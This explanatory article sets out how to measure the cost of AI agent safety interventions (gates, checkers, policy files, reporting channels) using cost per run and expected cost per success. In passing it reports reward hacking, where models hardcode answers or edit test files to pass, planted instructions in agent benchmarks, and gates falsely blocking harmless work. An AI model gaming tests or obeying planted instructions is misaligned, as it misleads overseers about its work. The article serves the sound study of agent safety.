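# Cost-effectiveness measures for AI safety interventions: cost per run, cost per success and their limits

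## Runs, arms, gates and successes: the terms and a worked example

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It runs a command or calls other software, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes. People who let agents edit code, change customers' bookings or access production servers usually add safety interventions, such as written rules, a channel for reporting problems, checks that can refuse an action, or a sealed-off machine. These interventions cost money, use model calls and take time, and they change how often the agent completes its work.

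Cost-effectiveness measures compare an intervention's cost with its results. They help show which of two interventions provides more safety and more useful work for the same money and time. The main measures are cost per run and expected cost per success. Cost per run is the average cost of one attempt at a task. Expected cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successful attempts.

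*AgentGuard* (2026) reports such figures for a coding-agent guard that learns its rules from earlier runs that went wrong. With the guard on, mean cost per run rose 2.5%, from $0.158 to $0.162, and mean time rose from 93.3 to 97.0 seconds. Three reviewers examined 300 guarded runs and judged that the guard had prevented an abnormal action in 129, though 29 of those also lost some legitimate work. They judged its effect adverse in another 32 runs, mostly because it had stopped harmless work. The rise in mean cost doesn't show whether the guard's benefits outweigh its harms.

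### The terms

A run is one attempt by an AI system at one task, ending when the system finishes, somebody stops it, or it hits a limit. Researchers also call a run an episode, a trial or a trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises several runs per task, because an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time.

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models the same nine programming problems under five conditions. Each model attempted each problem five times per condition, which makes five arms of 360 runs each. The models, problems and time limits are the same in every arm, so a difference in results comes either from the condition or from chance.

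A turn is one model call within a run, together with the action that follows it. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, describes a four-turn run in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and finds three failures; on the second, it reads two files; on the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again; on the fourth, it writes a closing message. Providers bill each call by the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) the model reads and writes.

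*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) counts turns differently. It defines a turn as one exchange between the agent and its surroundings, and in two of its three set-ups each turn takes at least three model calls: one to plan, one to act and one to check the action. If the check fails and the model tries again, the number of calls goes up but the number of turns doesn't. Turn figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

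A cap is the limit on turns, time or money at which the software stops a run. Under a cap of two turns, the agent in the example above would never have reached the edit. Sah and colleagues capped one of their models at 15 turns and the other at 30. A run can slightly exceed a cap on money. Claude Code, for example, checks spending against the cap only after each response arrives, and Anthropic warns that the last response can therefore push spending past the limit.

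A gate is a check that sits in front of an action and can stop it. A block is a single refusal, whether by a gate or by a restriction in the environment. The run usually continues after a block. In Claude Code's "auto mode", where a second model checks the riskier actions, the agent receives the refusal along with a reason and looks for another approach. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the process escalates to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, or ends if no human is available. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, once the checker has rejected three attempts within a turn, the last proposal goes through anyway, so the gate can delay a forbidden action without preventing it.

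A false block is a block of a permissible action, and researchers divide the number of false blocks by different totals. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, report the share of harmless calls that a gate denies. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports block precision, the share of blocked actions that would have broken a rule. A gate can score well on the first measure and badly on the second. If forbidden actions are rare enough, most blocks will be false even when the gate denies a very small share of harmless calls.

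The block rate is the share of runs, not actions, in which at least one block occurs. It can be much higher than the share of actions blocked. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls made by its own staff's agents. If these errors were independent, a run with 50 checked calls would have at least one false block about 18% of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one block, whether correct or not. Runs in which a block occurs are called blocked runs. Their counterparts in an arm without the gate are the runs that the gate would have blocked, and in a real experiment someone has to identify them.

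A success, or pass, is a run that completes its task. The evidence for it is the state of things at the end, whatever the agent claims: if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, Anthropic would look for the reservation in the database. A safe success is a run that completes its task without breaking a stated rule. Sah and colleagues score each run *i* twice, with success equal to 1 if the agent reached the goal and violation equal to 1 if it broke any rule on the way, and average the product over *n* runs:

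safe success rate = (1/*n*) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

A run that reaches its goal by breaking a rule therefore counts as zero, the same as a run that fails. *SkillHarness* (2026) uses this formula under the name "completion under policy", and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats the safe success rate as the main yardstick for enforcement. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that office-type agents encounter, 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs still completed their task, so a scorer that looked only at completion would have counted nearly all of them as successes. Some papers include the safety condition in the plain term "success", as Sigdel and Baral do with their "task success rate", which requires that the run broke no policy.

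### Where interventions act

The intervention that takes the least work is an instruction in the prompt, the text the model receives at the start. Gomez tested a brief instruction against reward hacking, which here means passing a test without solving the problem, either by writing the expected answer into the program or by editing the test files. All nine problems had a defective test setup, so honest work could fail. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs without any intervention and in 16.9% with the instruction.

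A policy document does the same job at greater length, in a file that the agent reads with its working material. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites a survey of 2,853 open-source projects in which 90.6% had a file of instructions for agents. It also cites an evaluation in which agents complied with individual policies only about 80 to 86% of the time. In Gomez's experiment, a policy document that named the forbidden shortcuts reduced cheating to 9.7%. The location of the text can matter as well as its content. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) distinguishes seven ways of instructing that agent, which differ in when the instruction loads, whether it persists through a long session and how much authority it has.

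Gomez gave the agents a reporting channel, a tool for reporting defective tests to an independent authority. The channel alone reduced cheating to 15.0%, and adding the policy document reduced it to 5.3%. The agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs without the policy and 26.4% with it. The prompts that introduced the tool also told the agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so these results don't isolate the effect of having somewhere to report. Gomez acknowledges that nine problems from one benchmark are a narrow base for conclusions.

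All of these leave the agent free to do the forbidden thing. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the software enforces regardless of what the model tries. Gates are a form of enforcement, and there are two main kinds.

In a model-based checker, another model (or the same one in a second role) judges each proposed action. Auto mode does this in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. On its own, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons about the case, which lowers the figure to 0.4%. But the slower stage also allows some actions that the filter had correctly flagged, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's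 wishes. The 17% is a rough number because the set is small and the company tested its own product.

A rule-based gate replaces the judging model with fixed code. The one that Sigdel and Baral built can allow a call, deny it, hold it for human approval or alter it, for instance by removing a password from the output. They compared five levels of strictness as five arms. The strictest prevented 68% of the unsafe calls that they had planted, against none with the gate off, while task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. The fall probably overstates what an agent would suffer, since the experiment replayed recorded sequences of calls, and a recording cannot look for another route after a refusal. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into a gate of this kind. On its retail customer-service tasks, passes slipped from 239 to 229 with the gate, but passes that contained a violation dropped from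 52 to 11. (Most of the 52 count as violations only on a strict reading of when the agent must ask the customer to confirm.)

A restricted environment works at a still lower level. A lecture on agent permissions at UT Austin distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask permission. The environment controls the first, through limits on files and network access that the operating system enforces even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. Most of the cost may fall outside the bill for a run. Anthropic describes sandboxing, the usual form of restricted environment, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

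*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared six arms of 384 runs each and found that guards in code were not consistently harder to get round than prompts. A short prompt left 27 violations and a "constitutional" prompt left none. A "local" guard in code left 22, and another that checks provenance left none. The best prompt and the best guard also had nearly the same number of compliant completions, at 365 and 367. The arms differed in how much of the policy each one contained as well as in how it was enforced, so the result doesn't show whether prompts or code work better in general. It does mean that a buyer has to compare the results and costs of particular interventions rather than choose by type.

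### An invented example

The numbers in the table below are invented and tidier than real data. An agent attempts the same 100 tasks once in each of two arms. On 20 of the tasks, the same 20 in both arms, it tries to take a forbidden action. In the first arm, nothing stops it. In the second, a gate blocks all of these attempts and nothing else, and the agent then has to find a permitted route or fail the task.

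| Invented example | Runs | Cost per run | Turns per run | Minutes per run | Total cost | Passes | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate: the 80 unaffected tasks | 80 | $1.00 | 20 | 10 | $80 | 48 | 48 |
| No gate: the 20 tasks with the forbidden action | 20 | $1.00 | 20 | 10 | $20 | 12 | 0 |
| **No gate: all tasks** | 100 | | | | $100 | 60 | 48 |
| Gate: the 80 unaffected tasks | 80 | $1.00 | 20 | 10 | $80 | 48 | 48 |
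| Gate: the 20 blocked runs | 20 | $1.50 | 32 | 25 | $30 | 6 | 6 |
| **Gate: all tasks** | 100 | | | | $110 | 54 | 54 |

Without the gate, the agent takes the forbidden action in all 20 affected runs. It completes the task that way in 12 of them and fails in the other eight. With the gate, it completes the task by a permitted route in six of the 20. The other 80 runs are identical in the two arms.

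The gate adds $10 to a bill of $100. It results in six fewer passes but six more safe successes, so whether it is worth the money depends partly on which of these a manager counts. People also wait 25 minutes instead of ten for a blocked run, and 14 out of 20 blocked runs give them nothing.

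## What a run costs in dollars, turns and wall-clock time

In the invented example, a run without the gate costs $1.00. A real bill for one run has several items:

cost of a run = tokens + checker calls + tool fees + human time + (set-up cost ÷ number of runs)

Providers sell tokens at three prices. Fresh input is text that the model reads for the first time. Cached input is text that the provider has kept from an earlier call and doesn't need to process again. Output is what the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer. Chen and Shi (2026), in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, give the prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as $3, $0.30 and $15 per million tokens, and add them up turn by turn:

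token cost = Σ (fresh input × $3 + cached input × $0.30 + output × $15) ÷ 1,000,000

The formula omits the extra fee that some providers charge for storing text in the cache. Chen and Shi are affiliated with Paritok, which makes software that shrinks the text agents re-read, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though several of their findings reflect poorly on such software.

Written rules and reporting channels add to a run's cost mainly as input tokens, because the agent's software sends them with every call. Chen and Shi counted about 29,000 tokens in the descriptions of Claude Code's 31 tools, a little over 900 per tool. At their prices, if the provider serves the added text from the cache after the first turn, one more tool of that size, such as a reporting channel, adds less than a cent to a 20-turn run, and a 2,000-token policy document adds about 1.7 cents. Without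 caching, the document adds 12 cents.

A model-based checker adds its own token costs. Tool fees cover anything billed by use, such as a paid search service or the rented machine that runs a sandboxed agent.

The cost of human time can easily exceed all of these. Suppose a reviewer who costs $60 an hour needs two minutes to judge a request for approval. That one review costs $2, twice as much as the invented agent's entire run. Benchmarks usually leave this cost out. For example, in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran their agents with permission prompts switched off.

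Set-up is the only item paid for in advance. *NOMOS* used 40 model calls to turn an airline's written policy into a gate. The calls cost $1.02 with a commercial model and nothing with a model run on the team's own premises, excluding the cost of the machine. The paper also compared a set of 16 hand-written rules, listing their cost as "engineer time" without an amount. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small checking model in about eight hours of GPU time, excluding the larger models that generated and filtered the training examples. A set-up bill of $1,000 adds $10 to each of 100 runs but only one cent to each of 100,000, so the set-up cost per run depends on how long the policy stays in force.

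### Why dollars and turns rise at different rates

A language model keeps no memory between calls. On every turn, the agent's software therefore sends the whole transcript again: the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far. If the first turn has *S* tokens of input and each turn adds *a* tokens to the transcript, a run of *N* turns reads

total input = *N* × *S* + *a* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

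The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. The table below shows the results for *S* = 20,000 and *a* = 2,000, with 500 tokens of output per turn, at the prices above. The input sizes are close to those in a session Chen and Shi logged, where the input grew from 23,275 tokens on the first turn to 38,744 eight turns later.

| | 20 turns | 32 turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 780,000 | 1,632,000 | +109% |
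| Tokens written | 10,000 | 16,000 | +60% |
| Cost with no caching | $2.49 | $5.14 | +106% |
| Cost with caching | $0.54 | $0.95 | +76% |

Without caching, 60% more turns more than double the bill. With caching, the repeated part of the transcript costs a tenth as much and the bill rises by 76%, which is still faster than the turns. Two of Chen and Shi's runs on the same task happen to fit this well: one took 10 turns and cost $0.268, and the other took 16 turns and cost $0.469, which is 60% more turns for 75% more money. (The cheaper run also had compression switched on, so the match is partly luck.)

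Caching can also reverse the relation, so that cost rises more slowly than the number of turns. The first reading of the instructions and tool descriptions is charged at full price, and a longer run spreads that charge over more turns. With a ten-to-one price ratio, the average cost per turn falls until about turn √(18(*S* − *a*)/*a*) and then rises. That is turn 13 for the agent in the table and turn 33 for an agent that starts with 60,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn. The second agent is plausible, since Chen and Shi found 44,000 to 65,000 tokens of tool descriptions once users had connected outside services to Claude Code. If it writes 300 tokens per turn, going from 20 turns to 32 is a 60% increase in turns but raises its bill by about 55%. The invented agent follows the same pattern, as its blocked runs take 60% more turns and cost 50% more.

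The discount applies only while the start of the transcript stays the same, and Yang and colleagues explain that changing even one byte invalidates the cached text. If a safety notice near the top of the prompt changes on every turn, for example because it contains the time, the provider would charge full price for everything after it. For the agent in the table, that could raise the cost of a 20-turn run from $0.54 towards $2.49, even though the notice is only a few words long. It makes sense to put text that changes at the end.

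### What wall-clock time adds

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end, including waits. It matters to whoever needs the result, and neither the token bill nor the turn count measures it. In the invented example, an ordinary turn takes half a minute, and a blocked run lasts 15 minutes longer. Its 12 extra turns account for six of those minutes. The other nine are spent waiting, for instance for somebody to answer a request for approval.

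It's better to record the time a request waits separately from the time a reviewer spends on it. A reviewer may leave a request for seven minutes and then spend two minutes answering it. Multiplying all nine minutes by the reviewer's wage overstates the cost of the review, but counting only the two minutes leaves out the delay's effect on everybody else.

Tests with simulated customers hide much of the delay and interruption that questions to real customers cause. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses another language model as the customer in its airline tests, so questions get answered without interrupting anyone's work. A real customer may take an hour to confirm a cancellation, or longer if they are asleep.

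Wall-clock time is also noisy because it depends on factors outside the experiment. A provider's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, and software that hits an error or a usage limit waits and tries again. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) reports 12.7 hours for one model's games but warns that an outage at the provider inflated the figure. If a researcher runs one arm in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in server load can look like an effect of the gate. Alternating runs between the arms would reduce this problem, though an outage can still affect one arm more than the other.

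### The example's cost per run

The figures for the invented example are averages over the 100 runs in each arm. With the gate, the agent uses (80 × 20 + 20 × 32) ÷ 100 = 22.4 turns per run instead of 20, an increase of 12%. The average time is (80 × 10 + 20 × 25) ÷ 100 = 13 minutes instead of 10, an increase of 30%. The average cost is $1.10 instead of $1.00, an increase of 10%. The percentage increase in time is three times the percentage increase in cost, so a manager who looks only at money will think the gate adds a much smaller burden than one who looks at time.

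All of these increases come from the 20 blocked runs, because the gate in the example checks actions for free. Real gates have two kinds of cost:

extra cost per run = inspection + block rate × extra cost of a blocked run

Inspection is the cost of checking actions, which the operator pays on every run, even when the gate refuses nothing. The rest of the cost comes after a refusal, from things such as retries and waiting. In the example, this part is 0.20 × $0.50 = $0.10.

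Suppose a model-based checker that costs half a cent per action replaces the free gate and makes the same decisions. With one action per turn, inspection adds 11.2 cents to the average run. The cost of 100 runs rises from $110 to $121.20, and $8 of the extra $11.20 comes from the 80 runs in which the checker blocks nothing. For an agent that rarely attempts anything forbidden, inspection could account for nearly all of the gate's cost.

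### What inspection costs in practice

Zheng and colleagues timed their checker, StepGuard, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. StepGuard is a small language model, with about four billion parameters, that examines each tool call before it takes effect. A check took 0.6 seconds on average. With 4.22 checks per task, inspection took about 2.5 seconds per task, or 7.24% of total task time.

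That percentage is a share of the time with the checker on. Relative to the remaining time, the increase is about 7.8%. Both figures cover only the checks, not anything the agent does differently after a refusal. The token count is less complete. Zheng and colleagues report 195.5 tokens per check, but this includes only the tokens that the checker writes. The checker also reads the user's request, the history of the run, the proposed action and the list of tools. If a checker reads the whole history on every action, its total input grows with the square of the number of turns, as the agent's does.

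A rule-based gate avoids this. The one in *NOMOS* needed about three microseconds per decision when the researchers replayed 1,801 recorded calls, and it makes no model calls while the agent works. They tested it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, against a checker in which a model reads the dialogue before every action that would change a booking. (They built this checker themselves, after another group's design.)

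The model-based checker made 347 calls over 250 runs, one for each such decision. Its runs averaged 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the rule-based gate. If inspection explains the whole difference, each call added roughly 11 seconds. But some of the difference may have arisen because each arm refused different actions, which left the agents with different things to do.

Runs with no gate took 20.1 seconds. The model-based checker added 85% to that, and the rule-based gate added 6%, or 1.2 seconds. The rule-based gate takes only a few microseconds per decision, so its extra 1.2 seconds must come from what the agents did after refusals or from ordinary variation in timing.

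A StepGuard check takes 0.6 seconds and the other checker takes 11, but StepGuard inspects every tool call, while the other checker inspects only changes to bookings, about 1.4 per run. An operator can therefore save on inspection by using a smaller model or by checking fewer actions, though either can let through more actions that should be blocked. With a smaller local model as the checker, the agent passed 16% of airline tasks on all five attempts, half the share it passed with the rule-based gate.

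Reddy and colleagues tested four hand-written gates on the same airline tasks. One refuses cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, another checks baggage charges, a third refuses changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth refuses changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. Each looks up the relevant entry in the database and applies a fixed rule, so the gates add no model calls. Reddy and colleagues give no timings, but such lookups are normally fast.

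With these gates, the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 refusals in the audit were all correct. The baggage gate costs about the same to run, but only two of its 42 refusals were correct, which makes it poor value. Finding this out took an audit against the correct solution to each task. That audit belongs in the set-up cost, and an operator with real customers would have to do it by hand.

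*AgentGuard* reports a different kind of measurement, a comparison of whole runs with 300 in each arm. The system adds instructions to what the agent reads, choosing from 15 rules the ones that suit the task, and unlike a gate, it never intercepts an action. With the rules added, dollar cost rose 2.5%, time rose 3.9%, and tool calls rose 4.1%, from 21.8 to 22.7 per run. These figures combine the money and time spent reading the rules with the effects of every change in what the agent then did. If some runs got longer because the agent checked its work and others got shorter because it gave up, the two effects would partly cancel. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, which matters because the differences are small.

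### When the units disagree

Turns and cost can vary widely between runs of the same task in the same set-up. Chen and Shi ran one coding task several times without changing the set-up, and the runs took between 7 and 18 turns. They were testing whether compressing the files an agent reads saves money, and they expected a saving of about 2% per turn. In one comparison, compression appeared to almost triple the cost, from $0.230 to $0.638. In another, it appeared to cut the cost by 43%, from $0.469 to $0.268. These differences came almost entirely from how many turns the agent happened to take. A handful of runs like these would be too few to detect a safety intervention that adds 2 or 3% to the cost of a run. The section on estimation covers how many runs are needed.

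Ranking the same arms by dollars and by hours can also give different orders, as it does in Potash's experiment, which isn't a safety test. Six language models played a guessing game in which one copy of the model had to identify a Wikipedia paragraph by asking another copy yes-or-no questions. Each model played 68 games with the same paragraphs.

| Model | Cost of 68 games | Hours |
|---|---|---|
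| GPT-5.6 Sol | $120.60 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | $70.02 | 25.3 |
| Kimi K3 | $68.72 | 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $66.21 | 12.7 (inflated by an outage) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $21.35 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | $16.26 | 7.2 |

The most expensive model was the second fastest, and the cheapest took nearly twice as long, so someone trying to save money would choose a different model from someone trying to save time. Potash attributes Grok 4.6's long run times to the amount of reasoning it wrote. In the largest games, it produced 134,138 output tokens, compared with 29,574 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

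Even token counts are hard to compare between providers. In the largest games, Anthropic served about 2.0 million tokens per game from its cache, Google 1.3 million and OpenAI only 127,000, although the workload was the same. OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in its output count, while xAI, which makes Grok, lists them separately. One Grok reply had 308 output tokens plus 3,853 reasoning tokens. Potash found that leaving out the reasoning tokens would understate Grok's cost by about 90%.

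### What a cost report has to state

Prices change, so a dollar figure needs the date of the price list and preferably the token counts, with uncached input, cached input and output tokens listed separately. Readers can then use the counts to recalculate the cost at current prices.

Caching is harder to handle. Yang and colleagues found no setting in the documentation that would force Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems to ignore cached text, so the bill for a run depends partly on what ran before it. If the arm without a gate runs first, its instructions may be billed at full price, and the same instructions then billed at a discount in the other arm.

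They take the median number of tokens that an arm's runs read from the cache on the first turn, and treat any run below the median as if it had read that many. They compared three versions of each agent: one with its usual tools, one with a command line and tools for reading files, and one that could only run code through a single tool. On computing tasks, the single-tool version of Claude Code cost less than the command-line version, the cheaper of the other two, by 24.6% with this adjustment and by 24.4% with every token at full price. For OpenAI's Codex, the same comparison gave a saving of 6.7%, which was within the noise and depended on the accounting method, so a small difference in cost is doubtful unless it appears in both calculations.

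A report also has to give the cap and explain how it treats runs that reach it. Yang and colleagues stopped any run that reached 60 minutes and counted it as a failure. Those runs would have cost more under a longer cap, which would have raised the average cost. If a gate makes runs longer, a short cap leaves out part of the cost the gate adds and may count runs as failures that would have succeeded with more time.

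Some runs fail because the test machinery breaks. Yang and colleagues reasonably exclude these from the pass rate, since a broken test gives no evidence about the agent. But the agent may have used tokens before the breakdown, and a reader needs to know whether the total cost includes those tokens. The same applies to runs that a researcher repeats after an outage.

Finally, a report should state who pays for human time and at what rate. When a security team spends two minutes approving an action, the cost doesn't appear on the bill of the team that runs the agent. If the report leaves out that cost, a gate that sends every doubtful action to a person will look cheaper than one that uses a paid model to decide.

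## Expected cost per success: definition, derivation and assumptions

In the invented example, the gate raises the cost of a run by 10% and lowers the number of passes from 60 to 54. Expected cost per success combines the two changes in one figure:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successes

If every pass counts as a success, the cost per success is $100 ÷ 60 = $1.67 without the gate and $110 ÷ 54 = $2.04 with it, an increase of 22%.

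For a finished batch of runs, the figure is the total cost divided by the number of successes, and it holds for any batch with at least one success. As a forecast, it is the amount somebody can expect to spend if they keep trying until they succeed. The forecast depends on several assumptions, some of which are often false.

### From the chance of success to the expected bill

Suppose each run succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier runs, and somebody keeps starting runs until one succeeds. Call the expected number of runs *N*. The first run always takes place. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the person is back where they started, with the same expected number of runs still ahead:

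*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *N*

Solving for *N* gives 1/*p*. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time needs 1.67 runs on average, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100.

The same reasoning works for money. If a run costs *c* on average, the expected spend *E* is the cost of the first run plus, if it fails, the same expected spend again:

*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *E*, so *E* = *c*/*p*

Nobody knows *p* or *c* exactly, so an evaluator estimates *p* as successes divided by runs and *c* as total cost divided by runs. Dividing the estimate of *c* by the estimate of *p* cancels the number of runs and leaves total cost divided by successes, as in the definition.

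### Why the cost of failures has to be included

The average *c* covers failed runs as well as successful ones. Writing *S* for the mean cost of a successful run and *F* for the mean cost of a failed one, *c* = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. Dividing by *p* gives

expected cost per success = *S* + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *F*

The fraction is the average number of failures before each success. At a success rate of 5%, there are 19 failures for every success, so the cost of a failed run matters far more than the cost of a successful one. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) applies the same formula to energy, time and tokens, and concludes that the cost per solved task depends less on the cost per run than on the success rate.

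Failed runs often cost more than successful ones, because an agent stops when it reaches its goal but may otherwise continue until it hits the cap. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares ways of connecting agents to tools on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

That paper nevertheless calculates its main cost figures from completed runs only and reports the cost of failure separately, on the grounds that the cost of a job is undefined if nobody finished it. This is a fair way to describe a finished job but a poor basis for a budget. If half of all runs failed and the two medians were typical, each success would take about 263,000 input tokens, more than three times the figure for completed runs.

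### Where the measure comes from

The ratio is older than language-model agents. Researchers who test optimisation programs, which search for the input that gives a function its best value, call it expected running time. Such a program often starts from a random point, gets stuck and has to start again. The researchers usually measure running time in function evaluations, the number of candidate solutions the program tries. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) defines expected running time, for a program that restarts after each failure, as the total number of evaluations in all runs divided by the number of successful runs.

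*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) traces the measure back to 1997. It favours such measures because their results are easy to interpret, for example that one program is seven times faster than another. The measure also puts a program that succeeds rarely but quickly on the same scale as one that succeeds often but slowly.

Erol, El and colleagues (April 2025) applied the idea to language models in *Cost-of-Pass*. For each problem, they divide the expected cost of one attempt by the probability of a correct answer. They call the lowest cost among the available models and a human expert the frontier cost-of-pass. For example, they estimate that an expert takes 12 minutes to answer a question from AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, at a cost of $9 to $20. On cost alone, a model that needs $30 per correct answer isn't worth using on that question.

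The human option also gives a finite cost to problems that a model never solves, which can change the average considerably. OpenAI's o1 cost about $0.52 per attempt at the AIME questions and answered 72.5% correctly, or $0.72 per success over the whole set. Erol and colleagues substitute a $20 expert wherever that is cheaper, which gives an average cost of $2.85 per question. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rankings are out of date.

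The comparison with a human is still useful for judging safety interventions. In the invented example, the gate leaves six more tasks undone. If a person has to do each of them for $20, that adds $120, 12 times the $10 increase in the agent's bill.

### Irregular's two cases

Irregular, an AI security company that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, calls the measure "Expected Cost per Success" in *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025). The company argues that a low success rate can be falsely reassuring. If a model succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to succeed for about $100, which many attackers can afford.

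Irregular illustrates this with results for one model on two of its challenges. In the first, the target uses a cryptographic scheme incorrectly. The second involves moving from one machine to others in a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Mean cost per run | Mean cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
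| Network movement and known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeds more than twice as often on the second challenge, but its cost per success there is over four times as high because failed runs are much more expensive. The averages imply that a failed run cost about $3.83 in the first challenge and $41.61 in the second, where it cost nearly six times as much as a successful run.

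Leaving out what the failed runs actually cost would hide this. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes SP1, an alternative to expected running time that assumes failed runs cost the same as successful ones. SP1 divides the average cost of a successful run by the success rate. For Irregular's challenges, it would give $169 and $172, making the two look about equally expensive to solve.

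The cap strongly affects these figures. Irregular stopped runs after 100 iterations in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second, and says this partly explains the difference in cost. If every successful run in the second challenge had succeeded before spending reached $15, stopping all runs at $15 would have cut the expected cost per success from $965 to at most $353. A lower cap can also raise the expected cost by ending runs that were about to succeed. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that the expected running time of an optimisation program can depend heavily on when it stops unsuccessful runs.

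Irregular also acknowledges that a skilled attacker with good tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and an unskilled one more. Prices fall, so a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and so Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly. It also notes that live systems have active defences and monitoring that a test may lack, which can change both the chance of success and its cost.

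The same formula can also help to judge a safeguard against misuse. An operator paying for legitimate work wants a low cost per success, but a safeguard works by raising it for attackers.

### How far actual spending strays from the average

The $224 for the first challenge is an average over many people who each keep trying until they succeed. Individual bills vary widely. The chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

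1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table below shows how many runs it takes to reach a given chance of success, assuming each run has the average cost.

| Chance of having succeeded | Misused cryptography: runs | Spend | Network movement and known flaw: runs | Spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | $27 | 3 | $121 |
| 50% | 41 | $156 | 17 | $683 |
| 90% | 135 | $514 | 55 | $2,210 |
| 95% | 175 | $667 | 71 | $2,853 |
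| 99% | 269 | $1,025 | 109 | $4,380 |

Half of those who attempt the first challenge succeed within 41 runs, for $156 or less. Someone who wants a 95% chance of success needs to budget for 175 runs, or $667, about three times the expected cost. Someone who budgets only the expected cost of $224 can afford 58 runs and has a 37% chance that all of them fail.

The spread is narrower when success is common. If every run costs the same, the standard deviation of the total spend (roughly, its typical distance from the average) equals √(1 − *p*) times the average. The standard deviation is therefore 99% of the average at a success rate of 1.7%, and 63% at the invented agent's 60%. The invented agent has a 97% chance of succeeding within four runs. The spread also matters less if an organisation needs many successes, because lucky and unlucky streaks partly cancel. Over 100 successes, even at a rate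 of 1.7%, the standard deviation of the total is only about 10% of the average.

Two agents can therefore have the same expected cost per success but very different risks. An agent that costs $100 per run and always succeeds has an expected cost per success of $100, and so does one that costs $1 per run and succeeds 1% of the time. But a customer of the second agent has a 37% chance of spending $100 without a result. Erol and colleagues note that their measure omits this variation, and suggest adding a measure of risk or reporting the median or worst case.

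The table's method is too crude when run costs differ a lot. Hansen and colleagues instead draw recorded runs at random, with replacement, until they draw a success, and add up the cost of every run drawn. Repeating this hundreds of times gives a range of possible total costs and shows how often the total exceeds a given limit.

### Time per success

The formula works for time as well as money. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five harnesses, which are the software around a model that supplies its prompts, runs its tools and determines when the work is done. Each of the 18 tasks required the model to produce a set of files. For each harness, they divided the total time by the number of runs that produced all the required files.

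Runs of a 3.7-billion-parameter model took about four times as long on average in a harness called OpenCode as in Mingbird, which Wang and Huang wrote themselves. But the time per complete set of files was 32 times as long, at 195 minutes for OpenCode and six for Mingbird. The remaining factor of eight comes from the difference in success rates. Mingbird produced complete sets in 15 of its 17 usable runs, while OpenCode did so in about two of 18, judging from its times.

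With the smallest model, anyone choosing a harness by time per run would have picked OpenCode, which had the shortest average run, at 2.4 minutes, but never produced a complete set.

The exact ratio of 32 deserves little weight. It depends on about two successes, and Wang and Huang ran each combination of task, model and harness only once. They also wrote the tasks, and a set counts as complete if its files exist, whatever they contain.

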